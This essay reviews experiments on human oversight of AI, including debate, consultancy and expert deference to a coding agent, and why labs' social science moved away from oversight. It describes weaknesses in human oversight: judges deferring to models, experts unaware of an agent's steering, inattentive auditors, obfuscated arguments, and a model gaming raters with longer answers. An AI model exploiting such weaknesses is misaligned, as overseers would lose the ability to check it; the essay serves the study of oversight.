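A consultant that is wrong half the time is unrealistic, since most chatbots do much better. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing oversight methods with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it would give if not assigned one. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be too. They knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they would by always agreeing with a leading model.

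They also reanalysed a well-known positive result from Bowman and colleagues (2022), whose co-authors included Askell and Dario Amodei. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, which Bowman and colleagues thought had helped.

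Another possible explanation comes from the transcripts. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. Recchia and colleagues think many people gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

This simple strategy can produce impressive scores. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, for a total of 55. The model gets 70 right, with its mistakes spread evenly. If the person answers the 40 they know and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, together they score

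40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82.

A person and a model together do better than either one alone, although the person never had to work out whether an unfamiliar answer was right. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

The number of messages is only indirect evidence, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues say only that deference may explain some of the gain. They found no such pattern in questions about long stories, where participants couldn't have read enough in five minutes to know the answer.

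They then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people recruited online talked with a model about difficult questions that each had two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. Participants who had first read model-written arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

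The second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants:

1. estimated how likely each of the two answers was;
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate;
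3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI;
4. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer. This half was right 73% of the time and the other half 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. The participants spent around 1,700 hours on research in total and did no better than if they had accepted every answer, since GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

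The research even made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several said they concluded the AI was correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. Specialists who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. But participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't simply copying it.

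The result fits what researchers have found outside AI safety. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better alone, adding the person usually made performance worse.

### Debate against a mistaken belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and recruited participants so that about half would start with the wrong general idea. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s was limited to exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

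Each participant chose between two statements like these and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single Claude consultant. In one condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. In others, they discussed the debate in small groups or with two AI models.

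The table gives the main results. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the method made no difference, adjusted because the researchers ran many tests.

| Condition | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
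| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The main finding is that people's scores rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, which matches 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. But the group started below 50%, the score expected from tossing a coin, so people who had guessed wrongly the first time might have done better just by guessing again. Comparing them with the consultancy group doesn't rule this out, because that group started at about 50%. A group that read something unrelated between the two answers would have shown how much scores rise without a debate.

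The final score isn't clearly better than chance either. If 92 people tossed coins to choose their answers, their score would be at least this far from half about one time in six. The final gap of about nine points between debate and consultancy is also inconclusive, because chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time with groups of this size. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people's answers improved after a debate, but weaker evidence that they ended up as good judges.

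Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit transfers to related questions, but the evidence is weak. The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% has an adjusted p-value of 1.0, and the unadjusted value would still be about 0.14. They point out that people scored almost the same on the related question as on the original one. But the margin of error on that difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better on the related question, so a large loss of the benefit is quite possible.

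The voting results are more promising. In a weighted vote, each person's vote counts in proportion to their confidence. If two people choose A with confidences of 50 and 40, and a third chooses B with a confidence of 95, B wins. This helps if confident people are more often right, as they were here. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. But only 28% of judgements were that confident. The researchers calculated the votes from answers they had already collected, so the method needs a new test. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy.

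The task was also much simpler than real oversight. Each question depended on a fact, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having specialists verify them. They also tried AI judges, which are much cheaper than people. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, which suggests that AI judges are a poor guide to how people would perform.

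### Experts working with an agent

Most of these judges were laypeople. In October 2026, Anthropic's alignment team published a study that tested whether professionals are harder to lead. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave a realistic task to 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. The specialists had to work with Claude Code for about an hour to estimate whether an advice programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it.

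The specialists had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For example, they could measure a farm's success by its crop per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each choice, a coin toss secretly decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was also told to switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option.

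The specialists went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. The four coin tosses alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Few participants seemed aware of the agent's influence. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

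Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents its study as one about human oversight, but the study doesn't measure accuracy. Both options were reasonable, so nobody who followed the agent was wrong, and going along with a sensible suggestion saves time. The same people might have resisted a bad one. It is more worrying that they rarely mentioned the agent, because this means a lab can't find out by asking its reviewers how much they defer. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though this matters less because the main effect was so large.

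*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study that came partly out of an internship at Microsoft, did check the quality of the finished work. Twenty professionals took a data science test that a large US company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to an AI agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise tended to break the task down and check the agent's work, even though they finished less. The effect is in the expected direction, but 20 people are too few to estimate its size.

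AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants. In one, people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time when they worked alone, but only 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. Nearly all the advice was wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more cautious and more accurate, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without AI. The researchers didn't test advice that is usually right, which is more common. If that advice has the same effect, weighted voting could work less well, because it relies on people saying when they are unsure.

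### The seven questions in 2026

This table sets the evidence against the seven questions from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

| Question | Studied? | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How good are untrained judges? | Yes | With research time, people were right 74% of the time, no better than accepting every AI answer (Recchia and colleagues) | Tests against models trained to win over those judges |
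| 2. Can we tell good judges from bad? | Barely | Confident judgements were more often right (Carro and colleagues) | The same judges' scores over hundreds of questions |
| 3. Does skill carry over between subjects? | Barely | None that is direct | The same judges' scores in different subjects |
| 4. Can we train judges? | Barely | Written suggestions didn't help (Recchia and colleagues) | Long practice with feedback |
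| 5. What do people judge well? | Partly | Debate helped with hidden stories, and less clearly with general facts | One method tested on many kinds of question |
| 6. Can we make debates easier to judge? | Partly | Debate beat consultancy in the New York study | Cross-examination tested on new judges |
| 7. Do people judge better together? | Barely | Weighted votes were right 65.3% of the time (Carro and colleagues) | A larger study planned for this purpose |

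Several studies have addressed questions 1, 5 and 6 without reaching a clear answer, perhaps because there isn't a single one. Debate seems to help when it gives judges information they lack, such as a quote from a story they can't see. It may help less when they have the information but can't follow the reasoning. Settling this would require experiments that vary the task while keeping the judges and the method the same.

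Very few studies have addressed the other four questions. In question 3, Irving and Askell asked whether a person who judges well in one subject also judges well in another. Carro and colleagues' transfer test doesn't answer this, because it measured whether a corrected belief affects someone's answer to a related question. Recchia and colleagues' participants answered questions in four subjects, and the data are public, so somebody could start on question 3 without recruiting anyone.

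Their results also bear on question 2. If some people were much better judges than others, their scores should have varied more than luck would explain. Across 48 questions, the scores of equally good judges would have a standard deviation of up to about six percentage points from luck alone. The actual standard deviation was four points in one group and six in the other, so the experiment gives no sign of the "superjudges" that Irving and Askell hoped for. It isn't strong evidence against them either. People could get three quarters of the questions right by agreeing with GPT-4, so there were only 12 questions on which a very good judge could stand out by catching a mistake.

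Many of these studies are also too small. If a new kind of debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 65%, an experimenter would need nearly 1,500 people in each group, each judging one debate, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Carro and colleagues had about 90 in their main debate group. They had calculated that 200 people in total would be enough, but they assumed a fairly large effect. Much larger experiments are possible, since one set of the persuasion trials had more than 76,000 participants. Judging a long debate takes more time than rating a policy, but that alone doesn't explain such a large difference in size.

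### Who runs the experiments

The researchers who ran these experiments work for many kinds of employer. Carro's team works at universities and research institutes in Argentina and Europe, and a Brazilian centre for AI governance helped fund it. Most of the institutions are in computer science or AI, though they include a neuroscience laboratory and a brain research institute. Recchia works at Modulo Research, a small company, and his co-authors were at two other small companies and three universities. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and the related Good Ventures Foundation paid for the project. Few of these affiliations are with psychology or economics departments, though an affiliation doesn't show what someone studied.

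AISI, where Irving was chief scientist, has most clearly repeated the 2019 call. In August 2025, he posted its research agenda for cognitive scientists, *Cognitive Science*, on LessWrong. The agenda credits the 2019 paper with inspiring many of its questions. Some are close to the original seven, such as whether it helps to pool several people's ratings or to let raters discuss a case first. Others are new, such as whether raters know how long to spend on a question. The best use of their time may be to answer both very easy and very hard questions quickly.

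AISI also wants researchers to run oversight methods with people when AI models can't yet carry them out well enough. It asks for a proper test of cross-examination, which seemed to help in OpenAI's practice debates but was left out of later experiments such as the New York study. It also suggests trying "prover-estimator debate", a newer method designed to avoid some obfuscated arguments. Nobody had tested it on people when Irving and two colleagues proposed it in 2025. AISI also suggests making small changes to a debate to see whether the judge's verdict changes. If it does, the verdict may depend more on the wording than on the truth.

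The last part of the agenda concerns people who check whether an AI agent is doing something dangerous. Automated filters would do most of the checking and pass suspicious cases to a person. AISI worries that nearly everything the person sees will be harmless, which makes it hard to keep paying attention. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone does this job, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, an auditor who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time.

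## Why most of the work went elsewhere

In its 2025 agenda, AISI called for much the same experiments as Irving and Askell had in 2019. In the six years between, AI labs hired social scientists mainly to study other things. Why OpenAI stopped its debates between people is a separate question from why so much of the labs' later social science was about usage, jobs, persuasion and wellbeing.

### What each explanation should look like

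There are seven main explanations, and each should have left different traces:

- Labs opened few oversight posts, and the sponsors of those posts changed employer. The work should have stalled where a sponsor left and restarted where the sponsor went.
- The early experiments ended in a theoretical problem. The researchers should have stopped soon after finding it, and later advertisements should have asked for theorists or machine learning researchers.
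- AI models became able to debate and judge, so people no longer had to stand in for them. The experiments should have stopped only once models could do this.
- Chatbots with millions of users produced new data and urgent questions. Usage studies should have multiplied after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.
- Regulators, courts and journalists asked about jobs, elections and mental health. New posts and papers should have followed their questions.
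- Many social scientists preferred other subjects. Oversight posts should have been hard to fill.
- There was no diversion, because labs hired different people for different jobs and the 2019 call only ever sought a few specialists. Hardly anyone should have moved from oversight to the other subjects.

The table puts the main dates side by side.

| Date | Oversight by people | Other social science, and product launches |
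|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI publishes the call and runs debates between people; Irving leaves for DeepMind | |
| May 2020 | | OpenAI publishes its GPT-3 paper |
| October 2020 | OpenAI's Reflection team advertises two machine learning roles | |
| December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano report the obfuscated argument problem | |
| April 2021 | Barnes has stopped working on debate, and Christiano has left OpenAI | |
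| 2021 | | DeepMind researchers publish their list of 21 risks |
| May 2022 | DeepMind advertises for a cognitive scientist | |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | | OpenAI launches ChatGPT, and Anthropic launches Claude |
| 2023 | Anthropic works on debates between AI models | OpenAI publishes exposure scores; Anthropic tests a public constitution |
| 2024 | Irving leaves DeepMind for AISI; Bridgers and colleagues describe their work with raters | Anthropic publishes its persuasion experiment and Clio; OpenAI appoints a chief economist |
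| 2025 | AISI publishes its agenda for cognitive scientists | OpenAI publishes large studies of usage and wellbeing |
| October 2026 | Anthropic publishes its study of 50 experts working with an agent | |

### When and why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's experiments ended between October 2020 and April 2021. In October the Reflection team still spent some of its time on debates between people. Barnes had moved on to what she called miscellaneous safety strategy by 8 April, when Filan released his interview with her.

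The project had already shrunk by then. Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 update listed two main researchers, down from four, with help from six other people and some contractors.

Barnes told Filan that the team had looked at obfuscated arguments until it was "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation", and then moved on. This is the most direct explanation available from anyone on the project for why the team stopped, and the dates are consistent with it.

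Barnes also explained why one unsolved problem could matter so much. She and Christiano mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI by debate. They were more interested in amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to a model. They thought debate had much the same weaknesses but was easier to test on people. Barnes said the detailed rules of their debates were in one sense "basically totally irrelevant", because the team was using the debates to separate deep problems from those a better rule could fix. Once the team had found a deep problem, more debates would probably have taught it less, though that is an inference from her account.

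OpenAI knew about the problem in theory while it was still trying to hire social scientists. Irving described a version of it in his April 2019 slides. In his example, Alice says there are no black swans, because Bob is clever and would have found one. Bob replies that he can't find one but that they may still exist. His failure is good evidence only if he is good at searching, which the judge may have no way to know. OpenAI's team gave up on debate only after meeting the problem in practice.

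Further experiments could still have been useful despite the theoretical problem. Barnes called the evidence for obfuscated arguments "really not very solid". She wanted someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but warned that people who failed to build good obfuscated arguments might only lack practice. In a later comment, Irving wrote that follow-up experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that too little empirical work had gone into the details as a result. One team stopped because of the theoretical problem, but that doesn't explain why no other lab ran the test Barnes suggested.

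Some of the later work tries to use theory to deal with people's mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) treats the person as a source of answers that are sometimes wrong, and examines when the procedure would still be safe. Such a result could reduce the number of experiments a lab needs, but someone would still have to find out whether real people's mistakes are the kind the procedure can tolerate.

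### The jobs followed Irving

Irving, the call's lead author, mentioned in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019. He had published the call less than a year earlier. DeepMind advertised for a cognitive scientist on his team in 2022. In April 2024 he joined AISI, which published its agenda for cognitive scientists the following year. The three clearest requests for this kind of researcher all came from organisations that employed Irving around the time of the request.

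The other early sponsors left OpenAI too. In a January 2024 interview, *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (Greenberg, 2024), Irving noted that none of the three people who wrote the original debate paper still worked there. He was at DeepMind, Christiano was at the research organisation ARC and Amodei was at Anthropic. Askell had also gone to Anthropic.

Irving still wanted cognitive scientists for the same reasons. He told Greenberg about an early OpenAI model whose raters preferred long answers. The model learned to use as many words as its limit allowed, and then to choose longer words. A lab has to study its raters to notice and correct such preferences, and Irving expected much of alignment to consist of this kind of work.

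The work continued for a while after he left each lab. At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano kept the experiments going for about a year. At DeepMind, Bridgers presented her research on raters three months after his departure, and her team published an account of it later that year. Having a sponsor wasn't always enough, either. Askell and Amodei co-wrote the paper on Bowman's 2022 experiment at Anthropic, but the company isn't known to have advertised a post like DeepMind's.

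Irving hasn't publicly linked his move to DeepMind with the fate of the experiments. But he did write that people who had worked at OpenAI and had a negative impression, including him, felt "constrained and conflicted" about speaking publicly. The lack of a public complaint about the programme is therefore only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Irving has been more open about why he left the labs altogether. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was progressing too slowly and that market forces put constant pressure on labs to favour speed over caution. He also thought that technical work close to policy was especially short of senior people. Although he was the most persistent sponsor of the call for social scientists, he spent most of his time at AISI on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

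### What changed when models could debate

The arrival of capable AI debaters can't explain why OpenAI's experiments with human debaters stopped. OpenAI had used people because models were too weak, and that was still largely true when the experiments ended. More than a year later, Irving told Filan that he still hadn't built a system for long debates.

A weaker version of this explanation fits the dates better. GPT-3 couldn't sustain a long debate, but it was good enough to be worth training on human ratings. Five months after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI was advertising for people to help align the model. Ouyang moved from work on debates between people to work on this kind of training. GPT-3 may therefore have drawn people and money away from the experiments, but no one involved is known to have given this as the reason.

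When models became better at arguing, Anthropic took debate up again, although the theoretical problem was still unsolved. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the company's research plans, describes "human-moderated" debates between AIs. In an autumn 2023 update, Anthropic described training a judge on questions with known answers and training the debaters alongside it. A debate could also end undecided if neither side made a complete case, so that the judge wouldn't have to rule on an obfuscated argument.

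Using AI debaters also doesn't remove the need to study human judges, and most of AISI's questions about raters apply however capable the models are. Model capability can explain why experimenters now seldom need human debaters, but it is a poor explanation for the shortage of research on human judges, unless labs expected AI to do the judging too.

### Millions of users

ChatGPT came out 19 months after Barnes's interview, so mass deployment can't explain why OpenAI stopped, but it could explain why other research grew later. Field reports that after Claude's launch, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team knew "frustratingly little" about what users were doing, so it built Clio and based much of its later research on the tool.

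Such data are cheap to analyse once a company has the users. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment on human judges took some 1,700 hours of freelancers' time. If that time cost $20 an hour, an assumed rate, the total would be

1,700 × $20 = $34,000,

which would pay for running Clio on about 69 million conversations. The comparison leaves out salaries and the cost of building Clio, and the two methods answer different questions. But a researcher at a lab could get a result from usage data much sooner than from a new experiment on judges. It is reasonable to infer that this affected which studies people chose to do.

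But interest in AI's effects on society predated the chatbots. Ganguli was still at Stanford when the GPT-3 paper alarmed him in May 2020. According to Field, he imagined how such models might change society over the next five years and decided he wanted to help guide them. He started the Societal Impacts team, and DeepMind's researchers compiled their list of risks, before either chatbot came out. The launches then gave this research more data and urgency.

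The teams that benefited were still small. In December 2025 the Societal Impacts team was less than 0.5 per cent of Anthropic's staff and had three more people than the DeepMind team that studied raters. With teams this small, a few hiring decisions at one lab could have changed which subject seemed to attract more staff.

### Questions from outside the labs

The November 2025 lawsuits can't have started the wellbeing research, because OpenAI and MIT had published their trial months earlier. But journalists and courts may have helped to expand it, since OpenAI formed its wellbeing council after press reports of harm to users.

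Andrea Vallone's career suggests that she came to wellbeing work from another problem with a released product, rather than from oversight experiments. *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* reports that she built OpenAI's "model policy" research team and worked on how to deploy GPT-4 before the company faced the problem of emotional reliance. She wrote that her research question had "almost no established precedents".

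Elections had a more direct influence. Field reports that before the US election in November 2024, Anthropic's safety staff used the Societal Impacts team's analyses to decide what to work on first. She also notes that Anthropic described its efforts to make Claude more politically moderate some months after President Trump banned federal agencies from buying "woke AI". Anthropic may have been responding to political pressure, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

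Economic research had support inside the labs from early on. OpenAI's researchers published their exposure scores within months of ChatGPT's launch, and both Ganguli's team and Anthropic's chief executive wanted to study the subject. Public authorities have also given some attention to human judges, through AISI, which is part of the British government.

### What social scientists wanted to study

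The best evidence that preferences mattered is Vael Gates's 2022 forum post. Gates had the right training for the oversight jobs but thought that running human experiments that imitated AI experiments as closely as possible sounded "not fun". Gates had gone into psychology to understand how people work, and felt that such experiments were not really about that. Gates was equally unenthusiastic about technical research with some social science, and preferred studying and supporting the people who work on AI safety.

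The objection has some merit. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* says that "we need to study humans", but the person in a debate experiment is there mainly to test a method. A psychologist might want to know why someone believes a fluent liar, while the engineer needs to know whether a new rule prevents this. AISI seems to have recognised the difference. Its agenda includes scientific goals as well as engineering ones, and describes a weaker party's supervision of a stronger one as an interesting problem in its own right, with representative democracy as another example.

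But Gates was one person, and according to the same post, the jobs were rare and very competitive. DeepMind also expected competition for its 2022 openings, and said it probably wouldn't hold another hiring round that year. It seems to have found a cognitive scientist. If most qualified people had avoided the work, the few jobs should have been hard to fill. The number of qualified applicants would show whether they did, but the labs don't publish it.

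It is hard to tell whether researchers preferred other work or had no opportunity to study oversight. Sophie Bridgers and Kunal Handa, for example, had both done research on how young children think. Bridgers went to DeepMind and studied raters, while Handa went to Anthropic and now studies the economy and how students use Claude. He may have preferred these topics to oversight experiments, but he isn't known to have had an offer to run any.

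### The case that nothing was diverted

All these explanations assume, perhaps wrongly, that the labs' social scientists might otherwise have worked on oversight. The economists who joined OpenAI and Anthropic had been studying the economy, and Ganguli had been thinking about AI's effects on society, so the jobs they took suited them. None of them is known to have given up an oversight post to take those jobs.

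The people who ran OpenAI's debates stayed in safety research or went into training models, and didn't move to the newer subjects either. Bridgers comes closest to an exception because she contributed to a paper on manipulation, but she was still working on oversight that year.

On this reading, people outside OpenAI expected too much of the call. The introduction to Askell's 2018 talk on the Effective Altruism Forum describes social scientists as best qualified to provide data about human preferences, which would include a great many people. If OpenAI only needed a handful of quantitative cognitive scientists, as Gates argued, there was never a large workforce that could have gone elsewhere.

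Some of the later work was also closer to the original programme than it looks. In 2021 Barnes told Filan she hoped someone would work out how to get large numbers of people to follow complicated instructions reliably, which human data teams now have to do. She also asked whether people with different moral beliefs agree about what good moral reasoning is. In their experiments with public input, the labs look for similar agreement, but about rules for chatbots.

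Even DeepMind's cognitive scientist was partly meant to help with human data. Irving told Filan that he created the post partly because getting good ratings took a lot of work. Just writing the instructions for raters was a research task, he said, because they had to cover so many subtle cases. He was also comfortable with a broad role for social science, and wrote while at DeepMind that he worked with social scientists in governance, ethics and psychology.

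The claim that no one was diverted from this work is less convincing as an account of the labs' priorities, because a lab can move away from a subject without reassigning anyone, by creating its new posts in other areas. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* invited applications from many fields, but by October 2020 OpenAI's Reflection team was advertising only machine learning roles.

Current staff lists can't show whether labs moved social scientists from oversight to other work. Suppose two labs each have two social scientists working on oversight and nine studying users. The first lab hired eight for oversight, later moved six of them to user research, and then hired three more to study users. The second hired two for oversight and nine for user research. Their staff lists would now look the same, even though only the first lab moved anyone away from oversight.

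To tell them apart, a researcher would need records for each year since 2019 of the posts each lab opened, how many qualified people applied, whom it hired and which team they had come from. Those records would show whether people had moved, but to find out whether money had moved, the researcher would also need managers' requests for oversight posts that executives refused. Many refusals in years when user research was growing would show that the labs had changed their priorities. If managers never asked for oversight posts, the no-diversion reading would be much stronger, because nobody would have been trying to build the larger programme.

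### How well the evidence supports each explanation

From most to least support, the explanations rank as follows. The order is a judgement, and several of them can be true together.

1. Labs opened few oversight posts and depended on a few sponsors. This fits the dates at OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI. It is also partly a description of the outcome, since it leaves open why other managers didn't create such posts.
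2. There was no diversion of people. This fits almost every career that can be traced, but well-known researchers are easier to trace than others, and it says little about money.
3. Mass deployment created data and questions. Members of Anthropic's team describe this themselves, and it is the best explanation for the growth of usage research. It came too late to explain why OpenAI stopped.
4. The early experiments reached a theoretical problem. Barnes's account makes this the best explanation for the end of OpenAI's programme, but it covers one small team.
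5. Outsiders asked about other things. This probably helped to expand research on elections and wellbeing, although some of that research came first.
6. Social scientists preferred other subjects. One well-qualified person said so, but the jobs were competitive anyway.
7. Models became able to debate and judge. OpenAI had stopped before they could, and Anthropic took debate up again as they improved.
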